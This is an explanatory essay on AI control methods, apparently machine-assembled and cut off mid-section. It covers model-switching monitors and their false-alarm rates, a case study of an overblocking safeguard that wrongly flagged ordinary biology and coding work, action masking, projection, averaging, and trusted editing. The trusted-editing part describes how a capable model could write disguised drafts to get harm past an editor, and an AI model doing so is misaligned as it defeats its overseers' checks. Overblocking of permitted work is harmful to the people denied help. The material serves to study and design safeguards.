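Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor flags 99% of dangerous requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it flags 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. About 99% of the 10,098 requests that go to the fallback are therefore harmless.

Catching more dangerous requests would hardly change this, because only one is still missed. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for even half of the switched requests to be dangerous.

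The fallback makes false alarms less harmful. If the capable model handles 80% of harmless requests well and the fallback handles 70%, refusing the 1% that the monitor flags would lower the overall success rate by 0.8 percentage points, while sending them to the fallback lowers it by only 0.1. This is a good reason to switch models rather than refuse, and it lets a company use a more cautious monitor. But the loss falls mostly on people whose work resembles dangerous work, such as a biologist whose every question triggers the monitor and whose success rate therefore drops from 80% to 70%.

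The published figures give only a rough idea of the false-alarm rate. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that is a share of sessions, not requests, and it includes correct flags. The system card reports that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects when developers accessed it without extra instructions. Since model switching was active in that test, a wrongly flagged request that Opus 4.8 answered would not count as a refusal.

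Benchmarks can measure the loss in performance more directly. paddo reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because tasks unrelated to cybersecurity triggered the cyber safeguards. The two models have identical weights, so the comparison isolates the effect of the safeguards.

### Complaints about wrongly flagged work

Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, complained that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. Anthropic did not dispute that the biology safeguards were too broad. In August, it explained that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months.

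Anthropic calls the deliberate overblocking a "safety margin". The classifier blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. After the Amazon report, it trained a new cyber classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

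In biology, by contrast, Anthropic reduced fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. It rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Most of the benefit went to everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Under the new rules, most of the earlier fallbacks were therefore unnecessary. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement doesn't include a miss rate for either version.

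Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic does not recommend Fable for professional biology or drug development. Anthropic offers professionals in these fields access to less restricted models after checking who they are. This check handles identical requests from legitimate and malicious users better than a more accurate classifier could, because it adds information that the text doesn't contain.

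### Visible and invisible safeguards

When a request appeared to concern the development of frontier language models, such as the design of large training systems, Anthropic originally weakened Fable 5's answer without telling the user, rather than handing the request to a trusted model. The company wanted to avoid helping competitors build powerful systems without adequate safeguards. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original system card, which listed methods such as modifying the prompt and altering the model's internal activations with steering vectors. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic estimated these measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

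Although the restriction had a small reach, its secrecy caused anger. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Critics feared that hidden limits would stop academics from benchmarking the model or using it for public-interest research. A researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or a safeguard made the answer worse. Users whose harmless work triggers a hidden safeguard also have no reason to report an error.

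Anthropic reversed the policy within two days of the launch and apologised. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune. Flagged requests about frontier model development now go to an Opus model, with the same notice as other fallbacks, which addresses the complaint about secrecy. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the change but said it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

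Notifying users weakens security, because attackers learn that an attempt has failed and can use this to find the monitor's limits. Hiding the safeguard keeps this information from attackers, but also from honest users. Anthropic now partly substitutes charges for secrecy. To discourage large-scale attempts to defeat the safeguards, it charges for blocked requests about biology, frontier model development and the extraction of internal reasoning, even when the model has produced no output. It says false positives are low in these categories. It does not charge for cyber requests blocked before any output, which suggests that false positives are more common there.

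A visible switch at least lets researchers measure the problem. The system card describes Fable 5's overall behaviour as a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's, so a benchmark score may reflect both models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* explains that the institute's testing software handles this by recording which model produced each answer. Under the original policy, that record would have listed Fable 5 for the weakened answers as well.

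## Masking actions before the capable policy chooses

A shield checks an action after the capable policy proposes it, whereas a mask removes forbidden actions from the policy's options before it chooses. A mask needs no fallback as long as at least one acceptable action remains.

### The masking formula

Let m(s, a) equal 1 if the mask allows action a in situation s and 0 if it doesn't, and write c for the capable policy. The masked policy is

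π(a | s) = m(s, a) c(a | s) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is the total probability that the capable policy gives to the allowed actions. Forbidden actions get probability zero, and dividing by Z(s) makes the rest add up to 1.

Suppose a capable policy chooses A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and the mask forbids A. Z is 0.4, so B rises to 75% and C to 25%. B is still three times as likely as C, because both are divided by Z. The mask therefore keeps the capable policy's preferences among the remaining options, which a fallback would ignore. Of all the policies that never choose A, the masked policy also has the smallest KL divergence from the capable policy, −ln Z, or about 0.92 nats.

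### What a mask does to learning

Policy-gradient methods train a network by raising the scores of actions that led to high reward and lowering the others. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four equally likely actions, in which the policy picks the first and earns a reward of 1. Without a mask, the update raises the first score by 0.75 and lowers each of the others by 0.25 (before scaling by the learning rate). If a mask forbids the third action, the first score rises by 0.67, the second and fourth fall by 0.33, and the third doesn't change. Huang and Ontañón prove that this is the correct gradient for the masked policy, so the standard theory still applies.

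One study tested masking in a simple strategy game where an agent directs units on a grid to harvest resources. On the largest map, a randomly chosen unit was valid only 0.34% of the time. Agents trained with a mask scored 40 points on every map size. Agents trained with a penalty for invalid actions, rather than a mask, reached 40 on the smallest map with the best penalty setting, but never averaged more than 1 point on the larger maps. Removing the mask after training lowered the score to about 34 on the smallest map and 17 on the two largest. An operator therefore can't assume that a policy trained behind a mask has learned to avoid the forbidden actions.

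*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains why learning without a mask can go so badly. For example, an agent might have to walk down a corridor and then descend a staircase. "Descend" is useless in the corridor, so training lowers its probability there. Because the network uses the same parameters everywhere, the probability also falls at the staircase, before the agent has reached it. The paper proves that this decline can be exponential if the network represents the two places similarly. A mask prevents the decline because forbidden actions produce no update.

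Q-learning works differently. It estimates the long-run value Q(s, a) of each action and moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′), taking the maximum over actions a′,

where r is the immediate reward, s′ the next situation and γ a discount factor slightly below 1. The mask has to apply to this maximum as well as to the choice of action. If a forbidden action in s′ has an estimated value of 10 and the best allowed one has 7, an unmasked maximum credits s′ with 10 points that the policy can never collect. The policy then learns to head for situations that look good only because of actions it can't take.

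### Where masks come from

Some masks come from a proof. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a range for each transition probability from data and calculates which actions stay safe across the whole range. It proves that every policy the mask allows is safe in that model, and that the mask allows every safe policy. The proof also applies to the real system with high confidence, if the ranges contain the true probabilities.

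Other masks come from rules, such as those of a game or the grammar of a programming language. These masks take little compute to apply, but they may not match what the designer wants. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) studies this mismatch and finds that well-matched masks help a small model more than a large one.

The trusted policy can also supply the mask, for example by allowing only actions to which it gives at least 1% probability. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) used a crude version of this in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*. One algorithm they tested learned from an existing controller's records but sometimes chose actions that never appeared in them. When they set the probability of such actions to zero wherever possible, performance improved strongly.

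### Harmful sequences of allowed actions

A mask guarantees that the actions it forbids have zero probability, no matter how strongly the capable policy prefers them. But the allowed actions can still be harmful in combination. If a mask stops an office assistant from deleting files but allows it to read files and send email, the assistant can still read a password file and email it to a stranger. The mask could forbid that email if the situation s included the history, but someone would first have to identify the dangerous combinations.

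The same gap exists in risk-based masks. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, allow an action if the risk of failure stays below a limit, assuming the safest possible choices afterwards. To keep the calculation manageable, they ignore risks the policy has already taken. With a limit of 20%, a policy could take an action with a 10% risk ten times in a row. The mask would allow each one, but the chance of at least one failure would be 65%.

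### Masking text one token at a time

Language models raise a further problem, because we usually want to restrict the whole reply, but the mask acts on each token. Suppose an email assistant writes two-word commands, and the only forbidden command is "delete everything". The model starts with "delete" or "archive" equally often. After "delete" it writes "everything" 99% of the time and "drafts" 1% of the time, and after "archive" it always writes "everything".

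| Command | No mask | Whole commands restricted | Each token masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Delete drafts | 0.5% | 1% | 50% |
| Archive everything | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The third column shows what we would get by generating commands without a mask and discarding the forbidden ones. The token mask gives a very different result. It has to allow "delete" as the first word, because "delete drafts" is still possible. Once the model has written "delete", the mask removes "everything", and "drafts" gets all the probability. Without the mask, archiving everything was 100 times as likely as deleting drafts, but with it the two are equally likely.

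Masking preserves the relative probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step, but not those of whole replies, because each step divides by its own normalizing constant Z and these factors multiply along the reply. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that this amplifies improbable outputs, because the method commits to an opening even when its most likely continuations are errors.

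Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked the language model Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then applied a grammar that accepts any five-digit binary string starting with 1, plus the string 00000. Only 30% of the masked outputs ended in 1. About half the time the model started with 0, and the grammar then allowed only 00000.

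The exact correction is to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing without a mask, would finish with an allowed output. In the email example, this chance is 1% after "delete" and 100% after "archive", which gives the figures in the third column. In general, calculating this chance requires summing over every possible continuation, which takes too much computation.

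Park and colleagues therefore approximate it. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts as an ordinary token mask, records how much probability it loses to dead ends, and adjusts later samples to account for it. They prove that ASAp converges to the right distribution, but convergence can be slow. On one programming problem, 1,588 of ASAp's 2,000 samples were correct, compared with 12 for ordinary masking. On another, where ASAp had barely converged, it produced 69 correct samples, compared with 363 for ordinary masking.

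Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, learn the correction in advance. They generate 1,000 unmasked outputs for each grammar and train a small model to predict, from the parser's current state and the next token, whether the finished output will be valid. On 14 grammars for short logical formulas, the simpler version matched or beat ordinary masking on 12, and took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. On average, the KL divergence from the ideal distribution was four to five times smaller than under masking. The results were less consistent for database queries, where ordinary masking was the most accurate on one of the four queries, the only one that combined several tables.

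Another option is to train the model with the mask in place, as *GrammarRL* (2026) does by rewarding complete masked outputs. This teaches the model to avoid openings that lead to poor replies, but it changes the model instead of restoring its original preferences.

These repairs recover capability but don't make the mask itself any safer, since plain token masking already excludes every forbidden output. The distortion can still matter for safety if it amplifies an improbable, harmful output that the mask doesn't cover.

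### Hard and soft limits when data are thin

A related problem arises when a new policy has to learn from the records of an old, trusted policy (the baseline) without trying anything in the real world. The new policy can easily overestimate an action that appears only once or twice in the records and happened to turn out well.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents a method called SPIBB. If an action appears in the records no more than a threshold number of times in some situation, SPIBB treats it as uncertain, and the new policy copies the baseline's probability for it instead of setting that probability to zero. The new policy gives all the remaining probability to whichever well-recorded action looks best.

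Soft-SPIBB, which Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) introduced in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaces the threshold with a budget ε in each situation:

Σ e(s, a) |π(a | s) − b(a | s)| ≤ ε, summed over actions a.

Here b is the baseline and e is an error estimate that shrinks with the square root of the number of records. The new policy may change any probability, but changes to rarely recorded actions use up more of the budget.

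Suppose the baseline chooses a familiar action 90% of the time and an alternative 10% of the time. The familiar action was recorded 400 times, but the alternative looks better in the data. If an action's error is 4 divided by the square root of its count, the two methods allow the alternative the following probabilities.

| Records of the alternative | SPIBB, threshold 10 | Soft-SPIBB, budget 0.22 |
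|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | Up to 20% |
| 100 | 100% | Up to 47% |

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SPIBB's policy falls short of the baseline by no more than

(4V / (1 − γ)) √( (2/N) ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ) − predicted gain.

V is the largest possible return, N the threshold, |S| the number of situations and |A| the number of actions. The predicted gain is the improvement that the data seem to show.

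This bound is extremely loose. One of their tests used a five-by-five grid with four actions and a discount factor of 0.95. With a threshold of 10 records and δ = 5%, the first term is about 181V, although no policy can lose more than 2V. Reducing that term to 0.1V would take a threshold of about 33 million records. Scholl and colleagues likewise conclude that useful safety bounds need huge amounts of data.

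SPIBB did much better in practice than the bound suggests. Laroche and colleagues repeated their grid experiment 100,000 times with different datasets. On average, ordinary learning beat the baseline, but it fairly often produced catastrophic policies. SPIBB's worst 1% of runs were at least as good as the baseline, except for slight losses with a low threshold and only ten recorded trajectories. But when the baseline was poor, SPIBB was too conservative to benefit much from small datasets.

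For Soft-SPIBB, Nadjahi and colleagues prove a maximum loss of εV / (1 − γ), but only for policies that also beat the baseline in every situation according to the data. With the budget of 0.22 above and a discount factor of 0.95, this bound is 4.4V. A budget of 0.005 would lower it to 0.1V, but the alternative with 100 records could then gain less than one percentage point.

Their second theorem drops that condition and instead assumes that uncertainty doesn't grow too quickly from one step to the next. Scholl and colleagues disprove the assumption with a simple counterexample. If one action leads to any of n situations with equal probability, each situation has only about 1/n of the records, so the error grows by a factor of about √n, and the assumption fails when n is large enough. They repair the proof by restoring the condition that the policy must beat the baseline according to the data.

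Despite its weaker theory, Soft-SPIBB outperformed SPIBB in Nadjahi and colleagues' experiments, both on average and in the worst runs. The experiments included 300 training runs on a simulated helicopter. The soft method can cautiously use moderate evidence that a threshold would either discard or treat as fully reliable.

Both methods inherit the baseline's flaws. If the baseline sometimes takes a dangerous action that is rare in the data, SPIBB takes it with exactly the same probability. Galesloot and colleagues address this with a mask. They estimate a range for each transition probability, calculate each action's worst-case risk, and remove actions above a set limit from both the baseline and the new policy. This guarantees, with a chosen confidence (90% in their experiments), that every allowed action meets the limit. The guarantee assumes that they know which situations are unsafe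 and which transitions are possible, and that some action always meets the limit. When none did, they allowed the least risky ones.

They ran each experiment 1,000 times on four simulated tasks. The mask helped most with small datasets. In a maze with two moving ghosts, the worst 1% of masked runs beat the average unmasked run at every dataset size. On a slippery frozen lake, masked policies trained on little data avoided the holes but never reached the goal. With more data, they performed as well as the unmasked ones.

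### When the mask is wrong

If a mask forbids a good action, then until someone changes the mask, the capable policy can't choose that action, however highly it rates it. Training won't expose the mistake, because the policy never tries the action and so never learns what reward it would have produced.

A mask does not reduce the probability of a bad action that it allows. In the first example, suppose that A and C are both harmful but the mask forbids only A. The probability of a harmful action falls from 70% to 25%, but the probability of C rises from 10% to 25%, because C takes a share of A's probability. If C earns reward, further training could raise its probability to 100%.

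Masks that designers estimate from data can make both errors. Galesloot and colleagues note that the mask is overcautious when the estimated ranges are too wide and misses real dangers when they are too narrow. Even with correct estimates, the masked baseline got worse in some of their tasks as the dataset grew, because narrower ranges brought more actions under the fixed risk limit.

How much harm an error does also depends on the action. Zabounidis and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which actions were valid in games where the true mask might not be available during use. Performance was only slightly lower on average, with a score of 43.2 compared with 43.9 under the true mask. But they warn that errors on rare, critical actions do far more damage than errors on common movements. For example, an agent that can't open a door when it reaches one may be unable to finish the task.

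When a mask removes actions whose probability under the trusted policy is below a threshold, raising the threshold blocks more correct actions, and lowering it allows more harmful ones. A 1% threshold removes an unusual but correct action to which the trusted policy gives 0.5%, but keeps a harmful action to which it gives 2%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% keeps the correct action but may also allow more harmful ones. The mask doesn't limit how often the capable policy chooses the actions that remain, so it may choose a harmful one every time.

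## Projecting and averaging continuous actions

A mask suits a policy that chooses from a list of options. Steering angles, forces and drug doses vary continuously, so a constraint can adjust an action instead of forbidding it. Projection moves the capable policy's action only as far as needed to pass a safety test. Averaging moves it part of the way towards the trusted policy's action.

### Projection to the nearest safe action

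For a proposed action a, projection executes

the safe action a′ that minimises ‖a′ − a‖²,

where ‖a′ − a‖ is the distance between the two actions. A proposal that is already safe doesn't change. If the safety test allows steering angles of up to 10° and the capable policy proposes 25°, the vehicle steers 10°.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the set of safe actions is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two safe actions contains only safe actions. Without this assumption, two safe actions might tie for nearest to the proposed action. Engineers usually satisfy the assumption by fitting a simple convex shape inside the true safe set, but projection then also changes safe actions that fall outside the shape.

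### Braking before a wall

Many projection methods write the safety test as a control barrier function. This is a number h that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit. An action passes if

rate of change of h ≥ −k h,

where k is a positive constant. In plain terms, the safety margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it. With k = 0.5 per second, a margin of 20 metres may shrink by at most 10 metres per second, and a margin of 2 metres by at most 1 metre per second. Under continuous control, the margin therefore never reaches zero.

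Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at speed v and can brake at up to b = 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/2b, so if the wall is d metres away, the spare distance is

h = d − v²/2b.

This falls at rate v as the robot approaches the wall, and at a further rate va/b if the robot accelerates at a, because its stopping distance grows. The condition becomes −v − va/b ≥ −kh, or

a ≤ b(kh/v − 1).

At 10 metres per second, the stopping distance is 10 metres and the limits are as follows.

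| Distance to wall | Spare distance h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 30 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 20 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

At 20 metres, projection changes a proposal to accelerate at 2 m/s² into braking at 2.5 m/s², and leaves a proposal to brake at 3 m/s² unchanged. A shield with the same model could let the robot keep its speed until it was just over 10 metres away and then brake fully. The barrier condition intervenes earlier and more gently, but makes the robot travel somewhat more slowly.

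Projection doesn't use a trusted controller's action, so it is exposed only to flaws in the test, though these can be serious. If the test assumes the brakes deliver 5 m/s² but they deliver only 4, a robot 10 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s will just pass the test, yet hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

### Why projection weakens the learning signal

At 20 metres from the wall, proposals of −2, 0 and +2 m/s² all become −2.5 and earn the same reward. If the best choice is to brake at 4 m/s², a learner that proposes +2 gets no sign that it should brake harder, because small changes to its proposal have no effect. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. When an action has several components, the learner can still discover which way to move along the boundary of the safe set, but it gets no information about the perpendicular direction.

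They compare two ways of training with projection. Both use a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow an action, and adjust the policy towards actions that the critic scores higher. In the first, projection is part of the environment, so the critic scores the proposed action and has to learn the effect of projection from data. In the second, projection is part of the policy, so the critic scores the executed action, and the training algorithm calculates how changing the proposal would change that action.

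Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable performance is the same whether projection is part of the environment or part of the policy. For one class of algorithms with randomised policies, even the training updates are identical. The approaches differ for deterministic policies. When projection is part of the environment, a perfect critic gives all aliased proposals the same score, but an imperfect one may happen to favour the right direction. When projection is part of the policy, the calculated effect of a change perpendicular to the boundary is exactly zero, regardless of the critic's accuracy.

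In the environment version, the standard remedy is again a reward penalty for interventions, proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. For the policy version, the study tested adding the same distance directly to the training loss, and also a new remedy that trains a second critic to predict the total of future penalties. The table gives average returns for TD3, which uses a deterministic policy, with the best of four penalty strengths. Values closer to zero are better.

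| Task | Environment | Environment, penalty | Policy | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the policy version did worse than the environment version on three of the four tasks. With the better of its two remedies, it matched or beat the environment version on all four, after allowing for random variation. The distance loss can push a proposal only as far as the boundary of the safe set, while the penalty critic can move it into the interior. This helps in balancing tasks, where the best action is often well inside the safe set. In the navigation task, the shortest route runs close to an obstacle, so the distance loss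 was enough.

The policy version took roughly 3 to 12 times as long to train. A reward penalty adds almost no computation, and on the quadrotor the strongest penalty cut the average number of interventions from 194 to 46. But the same penalty strength worsened the pendulum's return from −11.5 to −45.5, so the strength has to be chosen separately for each task.

### When two safe actions average to an unsafe one

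Averaging avoids aliasing as long as the capable policy keeps some weight. The rule is

executed action = w × trusted + (1 − w) × capable,

where w is the trusted policy's weight. With w = 0.5, every change to the proposal still changes the executed action by half as much. As *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) points out, switching is the special case in which the weight is always 0 or 1.

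An average of two safe actions can be unsafe. Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0), and a barrier at x = 5 blocks every point with y between −1 and 1. The trusted policy steers left, towards (5, 2), and the capable policy steers right, towards (5, −2). Both paths miss the barrier. With equal weights, the robot steers towards (5, 0) and hits the middle of the barrier. If the trusted policy has weight w, the robot crosses x = 5 at y = 4w − 2, so it crashes for any w between 25% and 75%.

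This argument comes from research on shared control, where a person and an autonomous system steer the same machine. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) uses it to criticize the averaging rule then common in assistive wheelchairs. Nearly equal weights can cause a crash, a large weight on the autonomous system overrides the person's safe choice, and a large weight on the person provides no assistance. Trautman proposes keeping several routes and choosing one that is safe and close to what the person wants. In the example, the trusted policy would offer its second-best route, to the right of the barrier. He supports the proposal with proofs and diagrams but no experiments.

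An average of two safe actions is also safe when the set of safe actions is convex. In the barrier example, the safe actions form two separate pieces, so the set isn't convex. In the braking example, the safe accelerations at 20 metres form a single interval, everything up to −2.5 m/s², so any average of two of them is also safe.

Convexity doesn't help if one of the actions is unsafe. If the capable policy proposes +2 m/s² and the trusted policy brakes at 5 m/s², the average reaches −2.5 m/s² only when the trusted policy has at least 64% of the weight. If 2 m/s² is also the most the motor can deliver, that weight is enough whatever the capable policy proposes. The required weight increases closer to the wall.

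Another option is to choose one command at random, with probabilities equal to the weights. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* uses randomness because no single command lies between "up" and "right". At the barrier, this works if the robot keeps to the side it chose, but if it chooses again several times a second, it may still drift into the middle.

A filter can also check the average before the machine acts on it. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) describes a collision guard that keeps the averaged command safe when an inattentive driver suddenly jerks the wheel. The same guard leaves the car stuck when it has to merge into heavy traffic, because the autonomous system can't find a route that meets its safety standard.

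*A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) applies a barrier condition after averaging the actions for a robot arm. In a simulated shelf with tight openings, collisions averaged 44 per run with no obstacle avoidance, 19 with a penalty for coming close and 17 with the barrier. With moving obstacles, the averages were 13.4, 1.6 and 2.1. The barrier's main advantage over the penalty was shorter and shallower contacts. Guler and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to control in discrete steps and to approximations in the calculation.

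Ten people also operated the arm in virtual reality. Averaging without the barrier increased collisions in cluttered scenes. Adding the barrier reduced them, but the fewest collisions occurred with the barrier and no averaging. The sample is small, but the results suggest that the safety came from the barrier.

### How the trusted controller's errors enter

Subtracting the ideal action from both sides of the averaging rule gives

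executed error = w × trusted error + (1 − w) × capable error.

Suppose the trusted controller's heading is always 2° too far left and its weight in the average is 30%. Even if the capable policy is perfect, the vehicle heads 0.6° too far left at every step and drifts about a metre off course every 100 metres if nothing corrects it. Under projection or switching, the same bias would have no effect as long as the capable policy's proposals were safe.

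A capable policy that trains with the average in place can learn to compensate for it, in this example by aiming 0.86° to the right. This recovers performance, but it also makes a fixed weight a weak restraint on a policy pursuing a harmful goal. The policy can exaggerate its proposals up to the physical limits of the machine.

### Learning the weight from reward

*Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024) lets the weight vary with the situation. Its method, RL-AR, averages the actions of a learning policy and a trusted controller. The controller uses an approximate model of the system to plan several steps ahead within safety limits. A small neural network, the "focus module", sets the controller's weight. This weight starts close to 1 everywhere, and training then adjusts it to maximise the estimated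 reward of the averaged action. Rarely visited situations have little influence on training, so the weight should stay high in them.

Tian and colleagues prove that the combined policy's expected reward differs from the trusted controller's by at most an amount proportional to 1 − w. They also show that the trusted controller's bias disappears only if w falls to zero once the learner has found the best policy. Raising w therefore limits the damage from a bad learner but increases the effect of the controller's bias.

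RL-AR was tested on four tasks: two simulations of blood glucose control, a chemical reactor, and a cart-pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole. In five runs on each task, RL-AR had no failures in the first 100 training episodes, while the learning algorithm alone failed in an average of 19 to 99 of them, depending on the task. After training, RL-AR outperformed the trusted controller on every task and the learning algorithm alone on three of the four.

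RL-AR's safety still depends on the accuracy of the trusted controller's model. Tian and colleagues varied two parameters of a simulated patient's response to insulin. RL-AR stayed safe when the model's errors were moderate, but when both parameters were far below the values that the controller assumed, in the worst case all 100 of the first episodes failed. The researchers attribute every failure to the trusted controller. Giving that controller nearly all the weight at the start does not keep the patient safe when the controller's own actions are dangerous.

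### AutoSafe's gradual average and hard trigger

The focus module has no separate safety check, so it can reduce the trusted controller's weight in a dangerous situation if that appears to increase reward. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check in a method called AutoSafe, which keeps the trusted controller and recoverable region of a Simplex system.

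At each step, AutoSafe does the following:

1. It calculates a safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the region and 0 at the switching boundary.
2. It sets the trusted controller's weight to w = (e^(p(1−m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1).
3. It executes the weighted average of the two actions.
4. If the margin reaches zero, it sets w to 1, and the trusted controller takes over completely.

The sharpness p determines how late the trusted controller gains influence. AutoSafe learns p along with the policy, within a range of 1 to 25.

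| Safety margin m | Weight if p = 1 | Weight if p = 5 | Weight if p = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 8% | Under 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 60% | 8% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Averaging also reduces the random variation the learner uses to explore. When the trusted policy has a weight of 60%, the spread of the learner's actions falls to 40% of its original size, so the system explores less as it approaches danger.

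Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with other methods on four simulated tasks, with five runs of each. Each cell of the table gives the average return, where higher is better, followed by the average number of safety violations.

| Method | Cart-pole | Glucose | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable policy alone | 479 / 74 | −155 / 24 | 0.6 / 2,437 | 602 / 1,896 |
| Hard switch | 385 / 0 | −124 / 0 | 17.5 / 50 | 1,881 / 0.2 |
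| Barrier projection | 448 / 44 | −143 / 13 | 132 / 877 | 13 / 17,502 |
| Learned weight, no trigger | 474 / 40 | −384 / 0 | 89 / 47,150 | 477 / 961 |
| AutoSafe | 478 / 0 | −131 / 0 | 741 / 0 | 2,015 / 0 |

The violations by the learned weight without a trigger, a baseline in the style of RL-AR, show why a weight trained only to maximise reward is risky. The poor results for projection are weaker evidence against barrier functions in general, because the barrier used here measured only the distance to each limit and did not account for stopping distance. In the braking example, a robot moving at 10 metres per second would fail such a barrier condition 15 metres from the wall, and no acceleration could make it pass immediately. Cao and colleagues report that their calculation often had no solution near the boundary, and that more tuning might have helped.

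AutoSafe's formal guarantee comes from the hard trigger and the trusted controller, as in any Simplex system. The averaged action has no such guarantee. Cao and colleagues note that averaging two commands within the motors' range gives another command within that range, but that command may still be unsafe. Their mathematical argument for the weight assumes that the safety margin changes linearly between the two actions, which is false in the barrier example.

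In practice, though, averaging the actions seems to have prevented many of the violations. The hard switch used the same trusted controller and safety region, yet it averaged 50 violations on the quadrotor, so the region can't have been completely reliable there. AutoSafe probably avoided violations by staying further from the boundary. This experimental result is encouraging, but it could change with a different task or learner.

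AutoSafe's zero violations on the quadrotor and the four-legged robot also depend on an early trigger, set halfway between the centre of the region and its edge on the monitor's scale. With the trigger at the edge, AutoSafe averaged one violation on each task. The early trigger reduced the four-legged robot's return by 42%, from 3,485 to 2,015.

A further cart-pole experiment gave the trusted controller the wrong goal. The controller always steered the cart towards the centre, while the task was to balance the pole up to 20 centimetres away. As this distance grew, learning with a hard switch stalled and the trusted controller kept intervening. AutoSafe learned a higher sharpness, which reduced the trusted controller's influence inside the safe region, and so reduced the bias it introduced.

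Cao and colleagues also trained AutoSafe on a physical cart-pole in three runs. A Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer, ran the policy 50 times a second while a workstation updated it. They report that the system stayed safe as its performance improved, and that the trusted controller's weight fell over time.

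## Letting a trusted model edit the capable model's draft

Paragraphs can't be averaged the way steering angles can, so one alternative for text is to have the capable model write a draft and the trusted model revise it, with only the revision reaching the user. This is called "trusted editing", a term from AI control, which studies how to get useful work from a model that may be trying to cause harm. Much of the evidence on editing, however, comes from research on correction models, which usually aims to improve answers from models that are merely imperfect.

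### The editor's worst draft

For a request x, let c(d | x) be the probability that the capable model writes draft d, and let E(y | x, d) be the probability that the editor turns that draft into output y. Many drafts can lead to the same output, so the probability of y is a sum:

π(y | x) = Σ c(d | x) E(y | x, d), summed over all drafts d.

Now let r(d) be the chance that the editor's output is harmful when it receives draft d. The overall risk is the average of r(d), weighted by how often the capable model writes each draft. An average can't exceed its largest term, so

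risk ≤ the largest r(d) over all drafts.

Nothing stronger holds in general, because the capable model might always write the worst draft. Suppose an editor lets harm through in 0.1% of ordinary drafts but in 20% of drafts that disguise the harm well. The overall risk is about 0.3% if 1% of drafts are disguised this way, and 20% if all of them are.

This bound doesn't include the editor's risk when it writes without a draft, so a model with no recorded failures as a writer may still be a poor editor. Tests on ordinary drafts measure the average of r(d), which can be far below the maximum.

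### How drafts mislead an editor

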